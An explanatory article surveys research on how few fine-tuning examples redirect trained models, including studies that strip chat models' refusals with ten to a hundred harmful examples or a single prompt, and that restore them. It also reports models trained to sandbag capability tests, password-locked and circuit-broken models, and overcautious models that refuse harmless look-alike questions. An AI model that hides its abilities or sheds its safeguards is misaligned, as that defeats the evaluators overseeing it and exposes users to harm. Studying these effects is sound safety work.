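# How few examples it takes to redirect a trained generative model

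## What does it mean to redirect a trained model, and how are the examples counted?

A generative model is a computer program that learns to produce text, images, sound or other output by training on a large collection of such material. Training sets the values of the model's weights, or parameters, which are numbers that stay fixed while people use the model. There are often billions of them. Redirecting a trained model means using a small amount of further training to change what it does, whatever the purpose. A company might redirect a chat model so that it writes in the house style, while a safety researcher might do so to find out how little training makes the model stop refusing harmful requests.

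Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, and training adjusts its weights to reduce its errors. According to Thinking Machines Lab's technical article *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025), the leading models have upwards of a trillion parameters and are trained on tens of trillions of tokens. Post-training then uses far less data to turn the model into something useful, such as an assistant that follows some instructions and refuses others. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) places a middle stage of training on curated text between the two. Fine-tuning means further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset, and it covers much of post-training and nearly all redirection.

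All of this training proceeds by gradient steps. In each step, as Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes it, the model processes a batch of examples, and the training program compares each prediction with the right answer to calculate the loss, which measures the mismatch. The program then works backwards through the network to find whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and moves the weight a little in that direction. A multiplier called the learning rate controls how far the weight moves. An epoch is one full pass through the dataset, so 1,000 examples in batches of 50 make 20 steps per epoch. An example is one training item, such as a prompt with its answer, an image with its caption, a recording, or a demonstration.

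### Ways of redirecting a model

The lightest intervention is to put a few worked examples in the prompt and let the model continue the pattern. This changes no weights, so it is not redirection in the strict sense. It is still the natural baseline, because if three examples in the prompt produce a behaviour, nobody needs training to get it. In 2021 prompting was clearly weaker than fine-tuning. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) compared OpenAI's GPT-3, with examples in its prompt, with a fine-tuned Google model one-sixteenth its size. GPT-3 scored 71.8 on a set of language tests and the smaller model scored 89.3. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, still found only modest gains from prompting open models from 2025, though the prompts added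 very little information.

Lester and colleagues were arguing for their own method, the soft prompt. A language model receives text as one vector (a list of numbers) per token. A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors that need not match any real token. Training adjusts these vectors and leaves the model's weights unchanged. For a model with 11 billion weights, a soft prompt of five vectors, each with 4,096 numbers, has 20,480 trained numbers. Soft prompts worked as well as tuning every weight on a model of that size, but did worse on smaller models. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a survey of such methods, reports that the 11-billion-weight model did equally well with 5 vectors or 150.

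Adapters are small extra layers that engineers insert between the frozen ones. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, objected that adapters slow a model down, because the hardware has to compute them in sequence, and proposed low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. LoRA also freezes the model, but it adds its trained numbers alongside the existing weight matrices:

W′ = W + BA

A weight matrix W commonly has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, the trained matrices are B, with 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A, with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general count of trained numbers as the rank times the sum of the matrix's input and output widths. Here that is 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or about 0.4% of the number of weights in W. The product BA is a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so every entry of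 W can change, but the changes can shift the matrix's output along at most eight independent directions. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. Afterwards, the developer can add BA to W and run the model at its original speed.

The fraction of numbers trained stays small over a whole model. For Qwen2.5-7B, an open Chinese model, *How Low Can You Go* (2026) counts about 2.5 million trained numbers at rank 1 and 81 million at rank 32. Full fine-tuning updates all of the model's roughly 7.6 billion weights.

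Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in what the data must contain. In supervised fine-tuning, each example includes an answer for the model to imitate, and the loss covers every token of that answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more probable. This requires prompts and a grader, but no answers to imitate. For a maths problem, the grader can be a few lines of code that compare the final number with the correct one. The feedback is sparse. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog essay, points out that an answer may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and receive a single score at the end, often just right or wrong.

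### Ten examples, five steps or five hundred

The number of examples does not fix the amount of training. Suppose someone has ten examples, each with an answer of 200 tokens. The number of steps is the number of examples times the number of epochs, divided by the batch size:

| Batch size | Epochs | Gradient steps | Answer tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 10,000 |
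| 1 | 10 | 100 | 20,000 |
| 1 | 50 | 500 | 100,000 |

All four rows count as "ten examples". The first two also have the same number of steps, though one uses each example once and the other uses each five times. Doubling the learning rate would also change the outcome without changing any number in the table.

The row with 100 steps uses the settings of a sample job in *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI's guide for outside developers. The guide sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50. Its sample data file contains ten questions about the weather, identical except for the name of the city. These count as ten distinct examples, but a model could hardly learn much more from them than from two or three.

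(OpenAI is closing this service. OpenAI notified developers on May 7, 2026 of limits on who could start new jobs, and a post on its developer forum, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, gives January 6, 2027 as the last day for existing customers. Others have moved the opposite way: Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service that lets customers fine-tune models on their own examples and rewards.)

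Kopiczko and colleagues found that training repeatedly on a small set of examples can work much better than training once on a large set. They trained Olmo3-7B, an open model, on worked solutions of up to 10,000 tokens each, varying the number of distinct examples and epochs while keeping the number of gradient steps at 51,200. One pass over 51,200 examples gave an average score of 17% on three hard mathematics and science tests, while eight passes over 6,400 gave 37% and 128 passes over 400 gave 38%. Part of the reason is that the model finished only 24% of its answers within the length limit after one epoch, compared with 89% after 32, and unfinished answers score nothing. More repetition does not always help. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, scored highest at eight epochs and less than half as high at 128.

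Reinforcement learning further widens the gap between the number of examples and the amount of training. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, raised a small model's score on a standard mathematics test from 36.0% to 73.6% by training it on a single problem. They copied the problem 128 times to fill a batch and sampled eight answers per copy, so each round produced 1,024 answers. The model's scores on other problems were still rising between rounds 500 and 2,000, and by round 2,000 it had written about two million answers to the one problem.

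### Examples-to-unlock and the dose-response curve

A count of examples is meaningful only when its conditions are stated. Examples-to-unlock is the smallest number of distinct examples needed to bring a specified behaviour to a specified level, using a specified training procedure and starting model. If the behaviour, level, procedure or starting model is left out, two researchers can honestly report ten and a thousand for what sounds like the same result.

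The natural way to measure it is with a dose-response curve, which plots the level of the behaviour against the number of examples. Imagine a chat model that replies in French to 1% of English questions. A researcher trains fresh copies of it on 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 examples of English questions with French answers, and they then reply in French 2%, 15%, 88%, 97% and 98% of the time. The curve starts flat, climbs steeply between three and ten examples, and levels off. The measured number for a level of 80% is ten, although the true number could be anything from four to ten, since the researcher tried nothing between three and ten. The measured number for 95% is thirty, and there is none for 99% because no copy reached that level.

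The dose-response curve also depends on what the researcher holds constant. With a fixed number of epochs, more examples mean more training steps, so the right-hand end of the curve reflects longer training as well as more data. If the number of steps is fixed instead, each example is repeated fewer times as the dataset grows. When the results of Kopiczko and colleagues are plotted with the number of steps fixed, the curve slopes downward, which would make no sense if only the number of examples were changing.

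The count also depends on how the examples were chosen. Ten examples drawn at random are not equivalent to the best ten out of a thousand, and in a set of ten, one odd example is a tenth of the data. Wang and colleagues chose their candidates after a preliminary training run on 1,209 problems, ranking each problem by how much the model's success on it had fluctuated. A strict count would include some of the data used for that ranking. The ranking mattered little in their case, because nearly every problem they tried singly, including low-ranked ones, raised the test score by some 30 points or more. Where selection matters more, a fair report gives results for both random and chosen examples.

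### Parameters, compute and bits

Few trained parameters do not imply few examples. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, shrank LoRA until it trained only 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all, and used reinforcement learning to lift Qwen2.5-7B from 76% to 91% on a set of school mathematics problems. The run went three times through about 7,500 problems, with four sampled answers to each, or some 90,000 answers. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. (The starting figure deserves some caution: under the different evaluation set-up that the paper uses for its harder tests, the untrained model already scores 88% on these problems, so part of the gain may lie in how the model presents its answers.)

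LoRA reduces compute much less than it reduces the number of trained parameters, because the training program must still run every token through the frozen weights. Thinking Machines Lab calculates that full fine-tuning of a square matrix of width N takes 3N² multiplications per token, while LoRA of rank R takes 2N² + 6NR. For the matrix above, where LoRA trains 0.4% as many parameters as full fine-tuning, that is about 50 million multiplications against 34 million, a saving of about a third.

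Bits are the closest measure of what the examples contribute. Thinking Machines Lab's rule of thumb is that typical text holds about one bit per token, so ten answers of 200 tokens hold roughly 2,000 bits, and that much capacity would be enough to memorise them. In the usual kind of reinforcement learning, a right-or-wrong mark supplies at most one bit per answer, whatever the answer's length, so a run with 10,000 problems and 32 answers to each supplies at most 320,000 bits. These figures are upper limits. In the one-problem experiment, the model was answering its training problem almost perfectly before round 100. Its marks then hardly varied and so carried almost no information, yet its test scores kept rising.

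Memorised detail is also of little interest if it helps with nothing else. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure that subtracts it. Excess description length (EDL) takes the total loss, in bits, that the model incurs on each training answer when it first meets it, and subtracts the loss the finished model would incur on the same number of new cases:

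EDL = (sum of first-encounter losses) − n × (final loss per new case)

If ten answers take 300 bits to encode when the model first sees them, and the trained model needs 12 bits for each new answer, EDL is 300 − (10 × 12) = 180 bits, or 18 bits per example. Training on random labels gives an EDL near zero because nothing in them carries over to new cases. Dividing EDL by tokens or trained parameters instead of examples allows comparison between runs with different example lengths or numbers of trained parameters.

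Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the same quantity as task complexity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. The program may contain compressed training examples, adapter weights or a prompt, so all three forms of adaptation can be measured in bits. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, was enough to raise the 32-billion-weight Olmo3's score on school mathematics from below 30% to 72%. Nobody can prove that a given program is the shortest, so every such figure is an upper bound.

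### What the training changes

The behaviour in the definition can be of very different sorts, and a number found for one says little about another.

Some redirection removes a trained habit that keeps the model from using an ability it already has. The standard case is refusal in chat models, which is measured by the share of requests the model declines. The often-repeated figure of ten examples comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), which also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets weakens refusals to a lesser degree.

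Elicitation brings out an ability that the model has but does not show, whereas teaching gives the model an ability it lacked. The two are hard to tell apart because, as Donoway and colleagues observe, a hidden ability and an absent one can produce the same score before training, and more data can raise the score in both cases. Sometimes the content of the examples shows which one occurred. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on one well-chosen mathematics problem improved a model's results in physics, chemistry and biology. The model must already have had the biology knowledge, since a mathematics problem contains none.

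A third kind of redirection changes the model's general character. The training examples come from one narrow area, but the model changes in conversations about other subjects, for example in its tone or honesty. Researchers have to test for this with questions unlike anything in the training data, and the number of examples they count as enough depends heavily on which questions they choose.

Finally, training can add a new subject or style. For example, someone might train an image model on a few photographs of a particular dog to get pictures of that dog on a beach. This counts as teaching because the model's earlier training didn't include this dog. It did include many images of fur, paws and beaches, so the photographs need to supply only what distinguishes this dog from others. Likeness alone is a poor measure of success, because a model that merely reproduced the photographs would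 score perfectly.

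## How many examples remove or restore a chat model's refusals?

Developers train chat models to refuse using many examples, about 100,000 for Meta's Llama 2 chat models according to *Shadow Alignment*, by Yang, Wang and colleagues. That paper and *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, both from October 2023, found that a hundred examples or fewer could undo most of that training. Researchers have since shown that a single example can be enough to remove refusals or to restore them.

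### Ten, fifty and a hundred examples

In the second of these papers, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. They then gave each model 330 other requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit, such as malware, fraud and violations of privacy. A third model, GPT-4, read every request with its answer and scored the answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5:

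| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The smallest number of examples tested that produced a harmfulness rate of at least 80% was ten for GPT-3.5 Turbo and fifty for Llama. GPT-3.5 Turbo's true number may be lower, since the team tried nothing below ten. Its rate had already levelled off by ten examples, and the drop from 88.8% to 87.0% at fifty is a difference of only six requests out of 330. Llama's rate was still rising between ten and fifty examples. But the team fixed the number of passes through the data, so more examples also meant more gradient steps (5 for ten examples, 25 for fifty), and the extra steps may explain as much of the rise as the extra examples.

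The choice of judge affects the measured result even more than the number of examples does. After ten examples, GPT-4 gave 88.8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers the top score. A simple search for stock refusal phrases counted 77.0% as non-refusals. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 10.3% of the same answers, and two other toxicity detectors flagged less than 4%. These three tools look mainly for toxic or explicit language, so they miss a calm, polite answer to a request for help with fraud. Judged by these tools alone, even a hundred examples would seem to have little effect.

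Yang and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models from five organisations on 100 examples each, then tested them on 200 requests from three categories that were absent from the training data. The original models complied with 0% to 25.5% of the requests, and the fine-tuned models with 98.0% to 99.5%. The team also varied the number of training examples for Llama-2-13B-Chat, which complied with 93.0% of the requests after 50 examples, 99.5% after 100, and 100% after 500 and after 2,000. Although the training examples were all in English, the model also complied with 98.5% of the test requests in Chinese and 92.5% in French.

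These rates are higher than Llama's in the table, probably partly because they were measured differently. Yang and colleagues counted every answer that went along with the request, however mild its content. When two people rated the answers for harm, they put 76% in the top category, close to the 80.0% GPT-4 gave the smaller Llama after the same number of examples.

### Losing refusals by accident

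A developer can weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned their two models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. One pass through Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama's from 0.3% to 16.1%. Dolly raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 4.5% to 23.9%, and Llama's from 0.6% to 12.1%. (The starting rates differ from those in the table because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model.) More training on Alpaca did not raise the rates further, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell to 23.0% after five passes, perhaps because the model had overfitted and become worse at answering requests, including harmful ones.

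The effect persists in newer models. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using only harmless data. In 84 of the 138, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points, which was their threshold for counting refusals as weakened. The kind of data made a large difference. In the main LoRA runs, which used 1,600 examples each, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 cases and Dolly in 18 of 21, with a median rise in compliance of 22 points for both. A set of coding instructions weakened refusals in 15 of 21. School mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly did not weaken refusals, but the mathematics problems raised one model's compliance by 23 to 35 points.

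Harmless examples weaken refusals much less, one for one, than harmful ones. In the runs that ended with weakened refusals, compliance had typically risen by 9 points after the first 200 examples and by 22 after all 1,600. Ten harmful examples had raised compliance in the 2023 models by 50 and 87 points. The models and judges differ, but hardly by enough to explain a gap that large. People can also deliberately remove refusals with data that look harmless.

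Chance affects these results more than most reports allow for. Cao and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset three times, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the order of the examples. Compliance differed between the three runs by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. A dose-response curve with only one run for each number of examples could easily show a jump or dip that would not appear in a second run.

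### From ten examples to one

Ten harmful examples are still enough to break down refusals in more recent models. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten, and its refusals broke down quickly whether they used LoRA or a method that edits the model's internal activity.

The smallest number of examples on record is now one. In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) found that training on a single prompt, with no answer attached, reliably removed the refusals of fifteen open models. The models have 7 to 20 billion parameters, and some write out their reasoning before they answer. Microsoft (2026), in its own account of the work, lists one of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, and members of the Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Qwen families. The effect spread well beyond the subject of the prompt. GPT-OSS-20B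 became more compliant in every category of SorryBench, a test of requests that a chat model ought to decline.

The ten-example and one-example results come from different models and different kinds of training, so the drop doesn't show that refusals have become ten times more fragile. As in the experiment with a single mathematics problem, "one" is the number of distinct prompts, not the amount of training. The one-prompt result does show that a developer cannot rely on a shortage of harmful examples to protect an open model, because removing its refusals doesn't take a collection of them. The experiment did not cover larger models or models whose weights are private. Most users never train the model they talk to, and Microsoft cautions that safety training is still useful because it reduces harmful output in many real deployments.

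### Adding refusals and bringing them back

Other work added refusals to models that had never learned them. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained three pretrained models, two sizes of Meta's LLaMA and one of Falcon, to follow instructions using 20,000 examples from Alpaca. The resulting models were helpful but unsafe. The team read one model's answers to 50 malicious instructions and judged 44 of them unsafe. They then repeated the training with 100 to 2,000 safety examples mixed in, most of which paired a harmful request with a refusal.

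The team scored the answers with a separate model it had trained on human ratings of harm. Harmfulness started to fall with the first 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000, or between 2% and 5% of the mixture, were enough to reduce it substantially. The wording of the examples also mattered. Models trained on refusals of harmful questions ("How do I...?") complied more often with harmful instructions ("Write a guide to...") than models trained on refusals of instructions.

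Adding more safety examples eventually made the models overcautious. Bianchi and colleagues asked each model 50 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as where to shoot a photo. The model with 2,000 safety examples responded to more than half of them with exaggerated caution. They suggest that the training data contained too few harmless look-alikes to teach the difference. They tested only direct requests, not the tricks people use to get around refusals, and they could not say whether larger models would need more safety examples or fewer.

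Qi and colleagues used some of these safety examples to test whether they could offset harmful ones in the same training run. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 91.8% after training on 100 harmful examples and no safety examples. Adding 10 safety examples lowered it to 72.1%, adding 50 lowered it to 26.4%, and adding 100 lowered it to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. With Alpaca in place of the harmful examples, 250 safety examples lowered the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and using 1,000 made no further difference.

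A much smaller number works when the safety training comes afterwards. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, first stripped several chat models of their refusals with 100 harmful examples. They then trained each one for ten passes on a single safety example, a harmful question with a two-sentence refusal. They reused the 330 requests from 2023 and measured the share that each model failed to refuse, with a separate classifier as judge:

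| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After one safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The amount of earlier harmful training hardly mattered. After 1,000 harmful examples instead of 100, one safety example brought the three models to 0.0%, 17.0% and 10.6%. Recovery also worked when the harmful data included a compliant answer to the question refused in the safety example. Ten safety examples, the minimum OpenAI's service accepts, brought GPT-4.1 from 96.4% back to 0.0%.

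Here too, the count of one leaves out what was needed to choose the example. Zhang and colleagues ran an automated search through 256 candidates for one that would return the model to its original behaviour on harmful requests without disturbing what it had learned since. The search required the original model, a set of harmful requests and data from the new task. A less carefully chosen example would still have restored most of the refusals. The team tested fourteen examples, one at a time, on a Llama-2-7B-Chat model that was failing to refuse 95.2% of the harmful requests. Three examples that showed a refusal of a broadly worded harmful request each reduced that figure to 0.3% or less. The other eleven, which dealt with particular subjects, reduced it to between 0.6% and 16.4%, and the example about malware was the least effective.

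The recovery also goes little or no further than the original safety training did. Mistral-7B still answered about one harmful request in six afterwards, because it had never been good at refusing. All three models in the table ended up refusing slightly more than they had at the start. This could be the beginning of the overcaution that Bianchi and colleagues found, but the team did not test the models on harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, so there is no way to tell. In a related experiment, the team wrote a safety correction directly into the weights, and when the correction was too strong, the model began refusing ordinary requests.

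### Is restoring refusals as easy as removing them?

In the smallest cases reported, one example was enough to remove a chat model's refusals and one was enough to restore them. This suggests that removal and restoration take equally few examples, but nobody has yet settled the question by testing both with the same model, the same kind of training and the same judge. The existing results still allow some comparisons.

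Safety examples may work better after harmful training than mixed into it. A hundred safety examples mixed with a hundred harmful ones left GPT-3.5 Turbo at 23.0%, while a single safety example after a hundred harmful ones brought Llama-3.1-8B to zero. The models, judges and number of passes differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that the most recent training has a large advantage. If so, restoring refusals gives no lasting protection. The recovered model is roughly back where it began, and there is no obvious reason why ten harmful examples would not work again.

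Restoring refusals also differs from creating them. Bianchi and colleagues needed hundreds of safety examples where Zhang and colleagues needed one. Some of that difference must come from the 20,000 ordinary examples that competed with the safety data in the earlier experiment. The starting models also differed, and Cao and colleagues offer evidence that this matters. They trained a simple classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using only the original model's internal activity, then applied it unchanged to all 138 fine-tuned versions. When the classifier read the activity at the last token of the request, it separated them as well as it had before fine-tuning, even in a model that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests.

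The change appeared slightly later, at the last token before the answer starts, where the classifier missed a median of 39% of the harmful requests in the models with weakened refusals. So the fine-tuned models still contained the information about which requests were harmful but had largely stopped acting on it. On this account, a safety example only needs to reconnect that information to refusing, and one example might well be enough. However, this evidence comes from models fine-tuned on harmless data, whereas Zhang and colleagues mostly repaired models fine-tuned on harmful data. A classifier can also find information that the model itself doesn't use. The position of the change fits the view that safety training acts mainly on the first words of an answer. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), harmful fine-tuning cut the probability that an answer would open with a refusal from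 0.52–0.92, depending on the model, to 0.03–0.07.

Removing and restoring refusals differ most clearly in what counts as success. Removal succeeds if the model complies with every request, but restoration requires it to decline harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. A model that declined everything would score a perfect 0.0% in the table above. Examples-to-unlock for restoration should therefore have two levels attached, one for harmful requests and one for harmless look-alikes. No published count for a single safety example meets that standard.

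Someone repairing a fine-tuned model often still has the original model, and so may not need any examples. Going back to the original restores every refusal at once but loses whatever the fine-tuning taught. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes a way to avoid that loss by taking the direction in the original model's internal activity that is associated with refusing and writing it into the fine-tuned model's weights, with no further training.

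### Do the models stay capable?

Chat models mostly keep their other abilities when their refusals are removed. Yang and colleagues ran all eight of their models through six standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and reading, before and after removing the refusals. The largest fall in any model's average score was one point, and one model's average rose by 2.6. Scores on individual tests changed more. Llama-2-13B-Chat dropped from 43.1 to 40.6 in mathematics, and one of the Baichuan models lost 6 points on everyday physical reasoning but gained 8 on a set of harder reasoning problems. Russinovich and colleagues also report that their fifteen models largely kept their performance on six benchmarks.

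Adding refusals also barely lowers scores on such tests. Bianchi and colleagues found that LLaMA's scores on three standard benchmarks changed by less than half a point between no safety examples and 2,000. Over the same range, the model was becoming overcautious with harmless questions, which benchmarks made of exam questions don't measure.

Restoring refusals with one example also preserves what a model has learned from fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to summarise conversations, which raised its score on that task from 42.5 to 71.3 and its rate of failing to refuse from 1.5% to 30.9%. One safety example reduced the failure rate to zero and left the summarisation score at 71.3. Using more safety examples made the model almost no safer and noticeably lowered its summarisation score.

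These results don't show how useful the harmful answers are. A model can keep its general knowledge, comply with a dangerous request and still get the answer wrong, and the usual measures aren't designed to detect that. Cao and colleagues, for instance, capped each model's output at 128 tokens, which is enough to distinguish compliance from refusal but too little to judge whether the answer would have worked.

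## How many examples bring out an ability the model already has?

You often can't tell from test scores alone whether training brought out an ability or taught it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding abilities that models already had. They trained the models to do a task badly unless the prompt contained a password, then counted how many examples it took to bring the ability back without the password. Because the password still worked, they knew how well each model could do the task and could measure how much of that performance further training recovered.

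### Abilities locked behind a password

Greenblatt and colleagues say a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary. The ability is hidden if such a prompt exists but the person testing the model doesn't know it. Safety researchers care about hidden abilities because a model might one day deliberately underperform on a test of its dangerous abilities, which is called sandbagging.

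Making a password-locked model takes a strong model and a much weaker one. The team fine-tuned the strong model on good answers to prompts that contained the password, and on the weak model's answers to prompts that did not. The password was an ordinary sentence placed before and after the problem. Most of the prompts with weak answers contained a different irrelevant sentence, so that the model would learn to respond only to the password.

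The locked models had about 7 billion parameters. The team tested them on writing short programs, solving competition problems from a collection called MATH, explaining what was wrong with a faulty program, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers dozens of school and university subjects. Each task had between 3,726 and 15,439 problems, which the team split into separate sets for locking, unlocking and testing. The unlocking demonstrations were GPT-4's solutions for programming and mathematics, reference explanations for the faulty programs, and the official answers for MMLU.

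On the three tasks with long answers, fine-tuning for many epochs on a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU needed a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried several ways of prompting, and found that worked examples in the prompt did not raise the scores at all and that only prompts very close to the real password helped.

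The team suggests that a long answer provides more information for training and is harder to memorise. A choice among four options holds at most two bits, while a 400-token solution holds about 400, by the rule of thumb of one bit per token. A model can also reduce its loss on a few letters by memorising them, without using the ability. To predict a long correct solution, it probably has to start solving problems properly.

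The demonstrations have to be good. When the team used answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below their performance with the password, and more demonstrations did not close the gap. Correct demonstrations can also fail if the model can't imitate them well. On the faulty programs, training on the reference explanations left a large gap, while training on the strong model's own explanations nearly closed it. This is a problem for safety testing, because people may be unable to write good demonstrations of a task that the model does better than they do. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities used demonstrations from an earlier Claude, which weakens the tests' conclusions.

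Oddly, training on the weak model's own poor answers raised the scores a little on two of the four tasks, which suggests that these locks were slightly imperfect. The effect was much smaller than that of good demonstrations, and it was strongest when the team trained for four times as many epochs.

### Unlocking one subject with examples from another

Unlocking usually spread well beyond the subject of the demonstrations. When the team fine-tuned locked models on 512 demonstrations from one area of mathematics, such as algebra, scores in the other areas rose as much as they did with demonstrations from all areas. Demonstrations of easy problems also unlocked the ability to solve hard ones. A model locked on both programming and mathematics recovered both abilities after fine-tuning on demonstrations of only one. On MMLU, the results varied more between subjects. Unlocking still largely spread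 to other areas when each had its own password, and it spread even with few demonstrations. The team suggests that answering correctly in general may be more salient to the model than answering correctly in a particular subject, such as biology.

That may not hold for a model that underperforms selectively. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) restored full performance to deliberately underperforming models with a single correct demonstration of the task. Demonstrations of other tasks did not work, and models that had not been underperforming deliberately sometimes improved too.

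If nobody can write good demonstrations but a program can mark the answers, reinforcement learning often works too, though it needs far more examples. One method that Greenblatt and colleagues tried ran for 50 rounds of 640 answers, or 32,000 marked answers. It recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and on explaining faults, provided that the locked model's initial answers were good enough. It did worse in mathematics, where a model imitating a very weak one rarely produced a correct solution to reward. It failed on models locked to produce random text, because they produced no correct answers to reward.

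### Some locks take more examples

A password-locked model is an easy case in one respect, because it has practised giving good answers to exactly this kind of problem. In a blog post, Roger and Greenblatt take the results as evidence that elicitation is fairly easy when good answers are salient to the model. They warn that a model that underperforms for its own reasons may have had no such practice, and might also influence what it learns from the demonstrations. But more capable models generally learn from fewer examples, so the number needed could also be lower.

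The number of examples needed also depends on how the lock is made. Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models, with 18 million parameters, to apply simple functions to rows of digits. Unlocking took two to four times as many examples when the lock was part of training from the start as when fine-tuning added it later, though the numbers were still small.

Circuit-broken models were a deliberate attempt to make unlocking harder. Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues introduced them in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Their training disrupts the model's internal activity when the password is absent, where ordinary password-locking only teaches the model to imitate poor answers. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tried to unlock both kinds, using two versions of Mistral.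 The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five runs where the method involved training:

| Locked model | Five examples in the prompt | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base version, password-locked | 57.8 | 39.2 | 28.2 |
| Base version, circuit-broken | 26.8 | 55.2 | 58.4 |
| Instruction-tuned version, password-locked | 51.4 | 21.5 | 17.8 |
| Instruction-tuned version, circuit-broken | 28.1 | 34.0 | 29.4 |

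The circuit-broken models were harder to unlock with examples in the prompt, but easier to unlock by fine-tuning. Because the difficulty depends on the method, anyone claiming that one lock is harder to break than another needs to name the method.

Fine-tuning recovered much less from these password-locked models than the results of Greenblatt and colleagues had suggested. Part of the reason may be that the study's benchmarks were multiple-choice, the format that had needed hundreds of demonstrations in 2024. The models did have the ability, since both password-locked versions reached 52% when Niyigaba and colleagues trained only a small set of selected components inside the model.

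Chance also affects the results a lot when there are few examples. In another experiment, the team instructed models to underperform and then fine-tuned them. Five runs with Qwen3-32B on a science test averaged 77%, with a spread of 32 points either way.

### A thousand examples for a chat assistant

Nobody knows in advance which abilities an ordinary model already has, so researchers have to infer them from the results. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed an especially broad inference of this kind, called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

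"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes fine-tuning LLaMA, a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts with answers. The researchers took 750 from public forums and how-to articles, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from an existing collection. The prompts varied widely, and the answers shared the same helpful tone. People then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants of April 2023 on 300 new prompts. They preferred LIMA's answer or had no preference in 43% of the comparisons with GPT-4 and 58% of those with Google's Bard.

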